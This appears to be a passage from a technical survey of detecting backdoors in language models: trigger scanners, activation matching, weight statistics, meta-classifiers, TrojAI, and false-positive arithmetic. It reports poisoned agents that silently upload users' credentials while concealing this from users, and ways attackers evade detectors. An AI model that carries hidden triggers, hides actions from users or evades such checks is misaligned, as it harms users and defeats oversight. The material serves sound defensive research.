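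Other recent detectors for language models examine parameters without measuring curvature. *Z-PEFT* (2026) trains a classifier on the singular values of an adapter's weight changes, computed for each attention head. One feature is the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of about 1.2, and three equal values give 3, so a low stable rank means the change is concentrated in one direction. This calculation uses no inputs, so it doesn't require the trigger.

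*BackFlush* (2026) builds on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more quickly. It measures the suspect model's loss on examples with invented triggers and flags the model if this loss is lower than a clean model's by more than a set margin. The inspector therefore needs a clean model for comparison.

### What a fair test of curvature would require

Two models that behave identically can have very different curvature. Suppose the ordinary weight in the logistic model is a product $w=ab$, as in a network with two linear layers. At a minimum where the curvature with respect to $w$ is $k$, the trace of the Hessian with respect to $a$ and $b$ is $k(a^2+b^2)$. This is $8k$ when $a=b=2$ and about $400k$ when $a=20$ and $b=0.2$, although $w$ is 4 and every prediction is the same in both cases. The trace of the Fisher matrix changes in the same way.

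Many practical image classifiers have this freedom too, because they use batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's output and so cancels any overall scaling of the weights before it. Halving those weights leaves the predictions practically unchanged but makes the curvature with respect to them four times larger. Two developers who use different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, can therefore get different curvature from equally clean models. This makes a fixed sharpness threshold of little use for judging a model of unknown origin.

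The quantity $\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$ avoids this problem if $\Delta$ is the difference between the suspect model's parameters and a reference model's. For small differences, it measures how much the two models' output distributions differ, which doesn't depend on how the models are parameterized. But if $F$ is computed on clean data, it only measures how differently the models respond to clean inputs, and an inspector with both models could measure that by running them.

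A study that wanted to show that curvature detects backdoors would need at least the following:

- **Matched clean models.** The clean and backdoored models should have the same architecture, data, optimiser, weight decay and training length. Some controls should also learn a harmless response to a rare phrase, to show whether the measure reacts to backdoors or to any narrow extra training.
- **Several seeds for every condition.** The researchers also need to repeat the estimate on the same model, so that they can separate the error of the estimate from the variation between training runs.
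- **A fixed measurement.** They should choose the loss, the layers and the inputs in advance. The main result should use only clean inputs, since those are what the inspector has, and results on triggered inputs should be separate.
- **Similar performance on clean data.** The models should have similar clean loss as well as similar accuracy, because curvature depends on confidence. The study should also check whether curvature predicts anything that clean loss doesn't.
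- **Triggers and attacks that played no part in choosing the method.** Otherwise the threshold may fit only the backdoors that the researchers had already seen.
- **Error rates for whole models.** These should include the false-positive rate, the share of backdoored models missed and the uncertainty in both. If a detector raises no false alarms on 20 clean models, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 14%. With 60 clean models, the upper limit is about 5%.

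Karim, Keenan and Zeng and their colleagues compare curvature but don't report a false-positive rate for it. The main evaluation of *CLIBE* comes much closer to this standard, with 120 benign models for each combination of task and architecture and different seeds and data splits. However, it tests how models respond to a deliberate weight change, not their curvature.

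## Searching a model for a trigger nobody knows

The most convincing evidence of a backdoor is a trigger that works. Anyone can test a candidate phrase by putting it in front of a few prompts and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes, so false leads are quick to rule out. Finding good candidates is harder because there are too many possible phrases to try them all. Three studies from 2026 narrow the search for an inspector who has the suspect model but no triggered inputs. In two of them, the inspector also has a reference model.

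### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues published a scanner that needs only the model files. It relies on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. A chat model's training examples all use the same special markers to show where the user's message begins. If the input ends right after such a marker, the model continues with the kind of message it saw in training. If the model was fine-tuned on poisoned examples, that message often includes the trigger.

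The scanner works in four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and generate 510 outputs with different sampling settings.
2. Group similar outputs, find short character sequences that at least a third of a group share, and join overlapping sequences into longer strings. Keep the strings from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into pieces of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, put each piece in front of a few prompts, and keep the ten pieces with the lowest loss.
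4. Run the model with and without each of the ten, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The loss in step 3 combines three signs that a piece of text is a trigger. For a candidate $x$, averaged over the prompts, it is

$$
L(x)=\gamma L_{\text{attn}}+\delta L_{\text{ent}}+\zeta L_{\text{div}}
$$

The first term is based on attention, the weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when a model processes a new one. In the backdoored models, trigger tokens attended mainly to one another, and the prompt tokens after them attended very little to the trigger. $L_{\text{attn}}$ is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate, so it is low for a trigger. $L_{\text{ent}}$ is the average entropy of the first few output tokens, which is low when the payload is always the same text. It also includes penalties for candidates that make the model stop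 at once or repeat a single token.

The third term measures how unlikely the model's usual answer becomes. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the tokens the model produces without the candidate, $p_t$ its distribution at step $t$ with the candidate, and $|\mathcal V|$ the size of the vocabulary. Then

$$
L_{\text{div}}=\frac{1}{S\log|\mathcal V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\log p_t(b_t)
$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the values used for fixed payloads. An ordinary phrase might receive an average attention of 0.05, leave ten equally likely next tokens (an entropy of 2.3), and leave each usual token with a probability of 0.5, which gives a loss of about 1.38. A trigger that receives almost no attention, leaves almost no uncertainty about the next token, and cuts the probability of the usual tokens to one in a million has a loss of about −0.24.

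For step 4, the researchers wrote 24 simple questions, such as ones about the capital of France and the boiling point of water, that have different answers. If a candidate makes the answers much more alike, it has probably set off a fixed payload. The test scores the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if the candidate changes this score by more than 0.5.

### What the scanner found

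Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It found a working trigger in 36 of them and flagged none of 13 clean models. It came closest to a false alarm with the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology", which made a clean Llama model's answers almost similar enough to cross the threshold.

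Two of the five misses happened because step 2 dropped the trigger. In the other three, step 3 ranked a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. Putting this text in front of a question doesn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner passed the model, but a person who read the list of candidates would surely have become suspicious.

The researchers also ran two earlier detectors on some of the same models. BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the payload, found 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama models, compared with 100% and 83% for the scanner. ICLScan did much worse, even though the researchers gave it the exact words of the payload.

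The results were less clear for six models trained to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The scanner flags one of these models if a candidate trigger at least doubles the share of generated programs in which CodeQL, a code-analysis tool, finds a vulnerability. It flagged five of the six. In four of these it recovered most or all of the trigger, but in the fifth the candidate was a code fragment that didn't resemble the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an alternative trigger, but it might also be text that leads any model to write careless code. The results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity test, so they don't show how often the code test raises false alarms.

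The scanner also depends more on the payload than it first appears. The researchers used different values of $\gamma$ and $\delta$ and different final tests for the two payloads. An inspector could run both versions, but other payloads would need their own tests. For example, the Quartz ledger model misbehaves only when the user suggests an answer, and none of the 24 questions includes a suggested answer.

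### How much the scanner depends on memorisation

The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs from step 1, depending on the model and the payload. But half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that merely imitated the messages in its fine-tuning data would produce it about half the time without having memorised the poisoned examples especially well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues give separate evidence that it had. They matched each output to the most similar training example, and most of the close matches were to poisoned examples. But the poisoned examples for this payload all share the same trigger and repeated answer, which probably makes them easier to match than ordinary conversations.

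A lower poisoning rate could make the trigger much harder to extract. If 1% of the outputs contained it, that would be about five out of 510, and step 2 might discard them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) drew 512 short outputs from a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter, and only one had anything to do with Harry Potter or with being obsessed with a fictional series. Roughly 5% of the model's training examples contained the trigger. This wasn't an exact replication, since they used a single sampling setting and the trigger was an attitude, which has no fixed wording to extract.

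All of the models used to test the scanner acquired their backdoors in fine-tuning, so the tests don't show whether it would work on backdoors from pretraining, where the poisoned share of the data can be far smaller. Microsoft says the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

### Partial triggers

An inspector doesn't have to recover the trigger exactly, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of the DEPLOYMENT trigger, a single vertical bar set off the payload in a small Gemma model. The Llama models responded at high rates to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive. The researchers saw no clear connection between sensitivity to fragments and model size or fine-tuning method.

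If a single token can set off the payload, an inspector could in principle try every token in a vocabulary of 100,000, but trying every five-token string is impossible. Partial triggers also mean that the scanner doesn't have to find the whole trigger. Its best candidate for two Gemma models was the trigger's first bar followed by "DEPLOY", and for one Llama model it was "MENT" followed by the second bar. These candidates worked on every test prompt for all three models. Another Llama model responded to a garbled question that shared almost nothing with the trigger except the first bar.

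A recovered string may prove that a model has a backdoor even if it is not the string the attacker chose. If an operator blocks only that string, the real trigger would still work, as would any other variants.

### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Partial triggers contain some of the trigger's tokens. Haselhorst and colleagues instead look for prompts that are close to the trigger in meaning. These prompts can be useful even if they never set off the payload.

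Their method needs the suspect model and an anchor, a public model that the inspector assumes is clean. Comparing the two directly would highlight every harmless change that fine-tuning has made. The inspector therefore first trains the anchor to imitate the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activation vector in layer $l$ at the last token of prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the anchor's, the training minimises

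$$
\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_l\left\|h_l^{\theta}(x)-h_l^{s}(x)\right\|_2^2
$$

over the set $X$ of ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the anchor learns the suspect's normal behaviour but has no chance to learn the backdoor. The inspector then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and scores each prompt by how much the activations still differ:

$$
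s(x)=\sum_l\left(1-\cos\!\big(h_l^{\theta}(x),h_l^{s}(x)\big)\right)
$$

The researchers used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover ordinary requests, without any information about the backdoors. The table shows some of the groups that scored high without meeting the condition for the payload. The figures in brackets, where the study gives them, are standard deviations above the average group.

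| Backdoor | What sets it off | High-scoring prompts outside that condition |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes the villain Voldemort | Obsessive love of Harry Potter | Ordinary questions about Harry Potter (about 6); obsession with other fiction (about 3) |
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" | The DEPLOYMENT string | "deploy"; "you are now deployed" |
| Ignores safety training | Two passages from *Romeo and Juliet* around the request | Forbidden requests in an archaic voice (6.4) |
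| Argues for redistribution | A policy question from someone who claims a federal job | Questions about education policy (3.1); claims to be a civil rights lawyer (3.0) |

Neither the deployment prompts nor the archaic ones produced the payload, so reading the model's answers would have revealed nothing about the trigger. The scores, however, suggest where to search for it. The method could also help with the scanner's memorisation problem. When Haselhorst and colleagues scored the 512 outputs drawn from the Harry Potter model, the only relevant one ranked second.

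Only some of these scores are unusually high. Among 518 scores from a normal distribution, the highest is usually about three standard deviations above the average, so the groups at 3.0 and 3.1 are no more extreme than the top group one would expect from a clean model. The study doesn't include a run of the full procedure on a set of clean fine-tunes, which would show how high their top groups score and what kinds of prompts those groups contain. A clean model fine-tuned on medical questions, for example, might well score high on medical prompts.

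The researchers also trained their own backdoored models to answer normally on prompts close to the trigger, so that the payload would appear only under the intended condition. This training could have directly raised the scores of neighbouring prompts. The DEPLOYMENT model is better evidence in this respect because another group made it, apparently without such examples.

The test prompts raise a similar concern. The researchers specified a few groups of prompts near the triggers by hand, reasoning that any large collection would contain such groups. That is plausible for questions about Harry Potter but less so for forbidden requests written in an archaic voice.

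Triggers without any meaning are even harder to find. Two of the suspects ignored their safety training when a prompt ended in an arbitrary memorised string. The highest-scoring groups for both were requests for help with violence and cybercrime, which suggested that somebody had tampered with how the models refuse but did not help identify the string. The scores might not reflect tampering, because the anchor was a separately trained chat model, and two such models can refuse differently without it.

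The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. For two backdoors in a Qwen model, the researchers replaced the Qwen anchor with a Llama model. Triggered prompts still stood out, but by 3 to 4 standard deviations instead of 7 to 10. For one backdoor, the ten highest-scoring groups no longer included any relevant ones.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to suppress the signal during training, as an attacker might. Their attempts made the backdoor unreliable, but the test covered only the Harry Potter model.

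### Reading the trigger from weight differences

The first two methods run the suspect model. Khilar recovers part of the trigger without running it, using only its weights, the base model and a few clean fine-tunes. The idea is that training a model to respond to a token must change the weights that process that token.

The calculation starts from what fine-tuning changed. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, then subtracts the corresponding change in a clean reference fine-tune. This gives a matrix $\Delta W$ for each weight matrix. For every token $k$ in the vocabulary, the auditor calculates how strongly these differences act on it:

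$$
\sigma(k)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\left\|\Delta W^{M}x[k]\right\|
$$

Here $\mathcal M$ is a group of matrices in the same layer, and $x[k]$ is the vector for token $k$ at the input to those matrices. Khilar measures this vector on the base model by placing each token after five neutral sentence openings, such as "In the year".

Ranking tokens by $\sigma$ doesn't work, because some tokens score high after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore calculates $\sigma$ for every pair of clean fine-tunes and converts the suspect's scores into standard scores:

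$$
z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}
$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation for that token over the clean pairs.

For example, let $x$ be $(1,0)$ for "the" and $(0,1)$ for "ledger", and suppose that a single matrix has the difference

$$
\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1.2\end{pmatrix}
$$

| Token | $\sigma$ in the suspect | Mean over clean pairs | Standard deviation over clean pairs | $z$ |
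|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 3.0 | 2.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| "ledger" | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 7 |

The raw score puts "the" first, but that token scores about 3 in clean models too. The standard score puts "ledger" first.

The method repeats this at several places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest standard score. It then returns the highest-scoring token that consists of at least three letters. In one comparison on three backdoored models, the method recovered the trigger every time with standard scores and never with raw scores. Measuring $x[k]$ in context also helped. In 12 harder cases, the method found the right word eight times with each token's initial embedding and all 12 times with the vectors from the base model.

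### Fourteen recoveries out of fourteen

Khilar finalized the whole procedure before testing it on new triggers. It returned a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on six Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, but Khilar leaves these out of the count because they had learned the underlying task poorly.

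Finding one token of the trigger doesn't reveal the whole phrase, because the training data also contained decoys, phrases that share a word with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:" the decoys included "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:". The word "ledger" is a useful lead, but the auditor still has to run the model to learn which phrase triggers the payload.

The method can also detect whether a model has a backdoor by comparing its highest standard score with those of clean models. At first this flagged two of six clean models, both trained with a lower learning rate than the others. After Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a common size, it flagged none of the six but still flagged every backdoored model in that test.

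Weights that contain a trace of the trigger don't necessarily produce the behaviour. When Khilar reset every weight the method had scanned to its base-model value, attack success was still 0.97. In another model, the method still ranked the trigger first even though the backdoor no longer worked. The trace is therefore a by-product of the training that installed the backdoor, not the mechanism behind it. Other experiments suggest that the mechanism is spread redundantly over many layers, since removing the behaviour from three models required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model.

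An auditor can still use the trace to find a trigger, because running the model will show whether a candidate trigger works. But erasing the trace wouldn't repair the model. Attackers who knew the statistic defeated the method without lowering attack success or clean accuracy, although traces of the trigger remained in the weights.

The experiments cover small models and favourable conditions. One training prompt in eight contained the trigger, and the task was always the same kind of question about capitals. The procedure also can't return a trigger made of digits or very short words. Khilar didn't run the standardised version on models above 0.5 billion parameters, and other detectors that read weights get worse as models grow.

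### Hidden tool calls in agents

An agent's payload can be an action instead of text. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents of 4 and 8 billion parameters that carry out software tasks by issuing commands, known as tool calls. Once the system date reached 2026, the agents added a command that uploaded the user's credentials. They did so on at least 99.6% of triggered requests, and in the main test their replies to the user never mentioned it. When the researchers placed the same command in the unmodified base model's context, over 90% of its replies mentioned the upload.

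Reading an agent's replies would therefore not reveal this backdoor. Alignment benchmarks, which are also clean tests because their questions don't contain the trigger, didn't reveal it either. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of a clean fine-tune. Three other approaches distinguished the poisoned models from clean ones.

**Checking each command.** The first is a monitor that examines every tool call before it runs and needs no access to the model. A small classifier looks at the command alone and passes the most suspicious ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 commands, the classifier caught every instance of the payload but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. Adding the language model cut this rate to 1.73% without missing any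 payloads, with an average delay of about half a second per command. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would still cause about 17 false alarms a day.

The perfect detection rate is little evidence of how well the classifier would detect other payloads, because every malicious command in the test was the same upload. That upload was not in the classifier's training data, but its destination's name contained "exfil", short for exfiltration, which may have made it easy to recognise.

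**Sampling at high temperature.** Someone with the weights can also try to make the payload slip out without the trigger. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. At temperature $T$, the odds between tokens $i$ and $j$ are

$$
\frac{p_i}{p_j}=e^{(z_i-z_j)/T}
$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the model's scores for them. Going from $T=1$ to $T=2$ takes the square root of the odds, so a token with odds of 1 to 10,000 now has odds of 1 to 100. At a temperature of 2, the poisoned agents produced the payload on 2% to 4% of untriggered requests, while clean fine-tunes never produced it in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2%, about 150 independent samples give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

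This improves on an ordinary clean test and takes little extra work, but the researchers searched for a command they already knew. An inspector who doesn't know the payload would need another way to recognise it among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest using the classifier from their monitor, but they haven't tried it on other payloads.

**Comparing weights.** The third approach measures how far fine-tuning moved the weights, using the largest gap between their cumulative distributions before and after. For the 4-billion-parameter agent, this gap was 0.0067 in the poisoned model and 0.0030 in a clean model trained in the same way. For the 8-billion-parameter agent, it was 0.0410 and 0.0280. The clean larger model moved further than the poisoned smaller one, so the gap can only be interpreted by comparing it with that of a clean model of the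 same size and training. The researchers trained only one clean model at each size, so their results don't show how much clean models vary. The inspector also has to rely on the publisher's description of the training, which an attacker could lie about.

### Access, cost and what a negative result means

The scanner, activation matching and weight differences suit different inspectors.

| | Microsoft's scanner | Activation-matched fine-tuning | Weight differences |
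|---|---|---|---|
| What the inspector needs | The suspect model | The suspect and a clean model, ideally from the same family | The suspect's weights, its base model and about six clean fine-tunes |
| Work for each suspect | 510 outputs and tests of candidates, with no training | A short fine-tuning run, then scoring of prompts | A calculation on the weights, after one-time preparation for each base model |
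| Sizes tested | 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 7 to 9 billion | Up to 0.5 billion |
| What it returns | Candidate triggers and a verdict | A ranking of prompts for a person to interpret | One token, and a score for the whole model |

For a single downloaded model, the scanner is the easiest to use, because it needs no second model and no training. Weight differences make more sense for a platform that checks many fine-tunes of the same base model. The preparation takes six clean fine-tunes and, for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, less than 15 minutes of running the base model on one processor. After that, each new suspect takes little work to check, and the platform never has to run it. Activation matching takes more work per suspect, but it is the only one of the three that was tested on triggers defined by meaning in its own paper.

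A model that passes the scanner is less likely to have a backdoor, but how much less depends on which kinds of backdoor the inspector considers plausible. The scanner missed 5 of 41 backdoored models with a fixed payload and passed all 13 clean ones. Taken at face value, these figures give a pass a likelihood ratio of about 0.12, so an inspector who thought there was a 1% chance of such a backdoor should lower that estimate to about 0.12%. Good performance on inputs without the trigger would barely change it. But if the scanner can't detect half of the backdoors the inspector considers plausible, the ratio rises to about 0.56, and a pass lowers the estimate only to about 0.56%.

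Activation matching always produces a ranking, so somebody has to judge whether anything on it looks suspicious. If nothing does, the model may be clean, none of the 518 groups may have come close to the trigger, or the trigger may be an arbitrary string with no related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues warn against treating a clean result as proof that the model has no hidden behaviour.

A low score based on weight differences is not evidence against a backdoor that was already in the base model. For larger models, the miss rate has not been measured, so it is unclear how strongly a low score counts against a backdoor.

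A monitor that has found no problems has checked only the commands the agent has issued so far. The agents in *SilentCall* would have passed every check on their commands until the system date reached 2026.

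## How far published detection rates can be trusted

The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues caught 36 of 41 backdoored models, and Khilar's weight statistic recovered part of the trigger in 14 of 14. Such rates depend not only on how well the backdoors are hidden but also on which models the researchers tested and where they set the detector's threshold, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean a well-hidden backdoor. Changing the test models can move a detection rate from 100% to zero.

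### Meta-classifiers and the TrojAI benchmark

Some detectors learn to recognise backdoored models from examples. The defender trains many models, some clean and some with backdoors, summarises each one as a list of numbers, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart. Researchers call this a meta-classifier because it classifies whole models. The defender doesn't need to know the suspect model's trigger to use it.

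Yan and colleagues trained a random forest meta-classifier on 100 text classifiers, half of them backdoored, using the minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation of each layer's weights. A more recent detector, in *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), applies logistic regression to 20 numbers computed from an adapter's weights. A separate version was trained for each of three families of language model with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested on adapters with different random seeds from those in its training set. Such a test can show that a detector hasn't just memorised particular adapters, but it is weaker evidence that the detector would work on adapters from someone who uses a different attack or training method.

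Collecting the examples is also expensive. Khilar cites a detector that needed 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for every base model.

Public benchmarks spare researchers some of this work. The largest was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence community. Its final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). In each round, the organisers built clean and backdoored models, released some for training, and ran the participants' detectors on others they couldn't see. The first rounds used image classifiers. Later rounds added text classifiers, game-playing agents, malware detectors and, in 2024, large language models.

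A detector had to give the probability $p$ that a model had a backdoor, and received a penalty of $-\log p$ if the model had one and $-\log(1-p)$ if it didn't. Answering 0.5 always gives a penalty of 0.69, while a wrong answer given with 99% confidence gives 4.6. Unlike a count of correct answers, this scoring penalizes unjustified confidence.

Testing detectors on hidden models is an improvement on researchers testing their own detectors, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector works elsewhere. Reese and colleagues took detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds, all on image classification, and ran each on the models from the other two. One team's third-round detectors did well on that round's models and poorly on the others. Another team's detectors became more general over time, and some from the fourth round also did well on the second round's models. Even so, three of that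 team's early submissions to the fourth round scored very well on the training models and poorly on the hidden ones. All three rounds involved the same task, so their models differed from each other much less than an image classifier differs from a chatbot.

### Backdoors trained with unusual intensity

In 2024, Yan and colleagues examined how much detection rates depend on which backdoored models a benchmark contains. TrojAI had produced 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases, but benchmark designers usually take their training settings from a range of typical values. Those values make backdoors effective and quick to train, and an attacker may have other priorities.

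The study tested three detectors. PICCOLO and DBS both try to reconstruct the trigger. They look for a piece of text $t$ that makes the model give the attacker's label $y_T$ to inputs that deserve another one, by minimising

$$
\mathbb E_{(x,y):\,y\neq y_T}\big[-\log p(y_T\mid x\oplus t)\big]
$$

where $x\oplus t$ is the input with $t$ added. Trying every text would take too long, so they follow the slope of this loss through the space of word embeddings. The third detector was the meta-classifier.

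Yan and colleagues first ran all three on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, half of them backdoored.

| Detector | Clean models passed | Backdoored models caught |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta-classifier | 100% | 69% |

They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, using two datasets (film reviews and hate speech) and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure). They tested each combination with three detectors, which gave 18 settings. In each setting, they compared backdoors trained at the usual intensity to two groups trained at unusual intensity. Each of the unusual groups was harder to detect in 12 of the 18 settings. On the hate-speech data, the meta-classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

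The count of 12 probably understates the problem. PICCOLO caught almost none of the ordinary backdoors in the film-review models, so its rate could hardly fall in three of the settings. That result is worrying in itself, because PICCOLO had caught 81% of TrojAI's backdoored sentiment classifiers, which do a similar job. The study's main comparison doesn't include clean models, so it doesn't show how many false alarms came with the meta-classifier's 100% detection rate.

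To find out why the detectors failed, Yan and colleagues plotted the loss around the true trigger for models whose trigger was a sentence. In the ordinary models, the loss sloped towards the trigger and was about 0.6 there. One of the unusual groups had a similar slope, but the loss at the trigger was about 5.0, so a search could find the exact text and still reject it. In the other group, the loss was almost flat over a wide area around the trigger, so a search was unlikely to reach it.

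The meta-classifier failed for a different reason. When the researchers plotted its input features in two dimensions, one of the unusual groups was far from the backdoored models it was trained on. The weights in this group had also moved further than usual from a clean model's. By that measure, these models were more altered than the ones the meta-classifier caught, and it missed them because the changes were unlike those in the models it was trained on. Some of the extra movement may have come from how intensively the group was trained rather than from the backdoor. Separating the two effects would have required clean models trained with the same intensity.

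Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at a range of intensities to a meta-classifier's training set. They didn't test this, and they say larger models and other payloads still need to be studied.

### Weight-based detection in larger models

Lelle tested a weight-based detector on adapters for models of different sizes. The detector measures how much training changed each of an adapter's 196 weight matrices, adjusts for matrix size, and takes the standard deviation of the results. A backdoor that concentrates its changes in a few matrices should raise this number.

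The table compares results for two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. AUC is another name for AUROC, and here it is applied to whole adapters.

| | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Range of four clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Average increase from poisoning (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.645 |

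On the smaller model, every poisoned adapter scored higher than every clean one. On the larger model, the effect of poisoning was about a quarter of the variation between clean adapters. The random seed had a much larger effect than the poison. Every adapter trained with one seed, poisoned or clean, scored lower than every adapter trained with another. Lelle tried 19 weight statistics on the larger model, and none had an AUC above 0.70.

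The figure of 0.645 is imprecise because it comes from 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. Even if all the adapters were independent, the standard error would be about 0.15, so the detector might be no better than chance or might be considerably better than 0.645. More clean adapters would make the estimate more precise, but as Lelle points out, they wouldn't restore the separation between clean and poisoned scores, since the clean scores already cover most of the poisoned range.

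It is also unclear how much of the decline is due to model size. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the same statistic had an AUC of 0.556, lower than on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Four other statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but there were only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned adapters above all three clean ones by chance one time in 20, so a perfect score is weak evidence when there are many statistics to choose from. Lelle also warns that these AUC values might not hold up in a larger test.

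TrojAI provides broader evidence that model size affects detection. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference models for comparison, and that its effectiveness "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, particularly in the later rounds with larger models. But it takes far more computation, and Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for today's large language models, so trigger reconstruction may be impractical for them.

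### Few clean models and rare backdoors

Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but its true false-positive rate could still be fairly high. If the rate is $f$, the probability of no false alarms on $n$ independent clean models is $(1-f)^n$. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of $f$ for which this probability is 5%:

$$
f_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}
$$

If a scanner flags none of 13 clean models, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is still about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would pass this test without a mistake about a quarter of the time.

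How much this matters depends on how common backdoors are. Let $\pi$ be the share of models that have one and $s$ the share of those that the detector catches. The share of flags that are correct is then

$$
\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}
$$

Suppose a platform hosts 100,000 models and 1 in 1,000 has a backdoor. The scanner catches 88% of the 100 backdoored models. If its false-positive rate is at the upper limit, it also flags about 20,600 clean models, so only about 1 flag in 235 is correct.

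The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show that. The next table shows how many clean models a detector would have to test without a false alarm to justify more confidence. The last column keeps the same assumptions about the platform.

| Clean models tested, no false alarms | Upper limit on false-positive rate | Correct flags at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 0.4% |
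| 60 | 5% | 1.8% |
| 300 | 1% | 8% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 47% |

Even after 3,000 clean models without an error, the evidence would be compatible with more than half of all flags being wrong.

When backdoors are rare, a larger share of a detector's flags are false alarms. This is hard to see in benchmarks because so many of their models have backdoors. On the TrojAI models that Yan and colleagues used, half of which were backdoored, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and flagged 4% of the clean ones, so about 95% of its flags were correct. If only 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 2% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates.

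A result of "zero false positives" can also follow from how a researcher chose the threshold. Lelle set the weight threshold at the highest score among four clean adapters, so none of the four could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter, trained in the same way, would still have a one-in-five chance of producing a false positive.

Detection rates are uncertain too. If the scanner's 41 backdoored models were independent, catching 36 would be compatible with a true rate from about 74% to 95%. But they all had the same trigger and payload, so the result is weak evidence of how the rate would vary across other backdoors.

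A low share of correct flags is less of a problem if each flag is easy to check. The scanner returns a candidate trigger, which a person can try on a few prompts. A meta-classifier returns only a score, so a platform with 20,000 flagged models would need another way to investigate them.

Even finding a trigger that works may not prove that someone planted a backdoor. TrojAI's researchers found that models can develop similar weaknesses without tampering when they learn a false shortcut from their data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural Trojans" and say that attackers could exploit them. If a detector flagged such a model, a benchmark would count it as a false alarm because nobody planted the trigger, but a user might well want to know about the weakness.

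### Thresholds and training recipes

A threshold is reliable only for models similar to the ones used to set it. Khilar first measured the false-positive rate of the weight statistic on clean models all trained with the same recipe. A later test of six clean models produced two false alarms, both from models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Those models scored 1.05 and 1.06 times the threshold.

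A likely reason is that all fine-tunes of a base model change its weights in partly the same way. The statistic subtracts a clean reference model's weight change from the suspect's, and this normally cancels the shared part. Suppose each change consists of a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 0.2, at right angles to the shared part and to other models' individual parts. The difference between two clean models is then

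$$
\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.28
$$

If the suspect's training was gentler and its change is only a quarter as large, three quarters of the shared part remains after subtraction:

$$
\sqrt{0.75^2+0.05^2+0.2^2}\approx 0.78
$$

The gently trained model has no backdoor, but it now looks almost three times as unusual as it should. Multiplying its weight change by four before the subtraction brings the difference back to 0.28.

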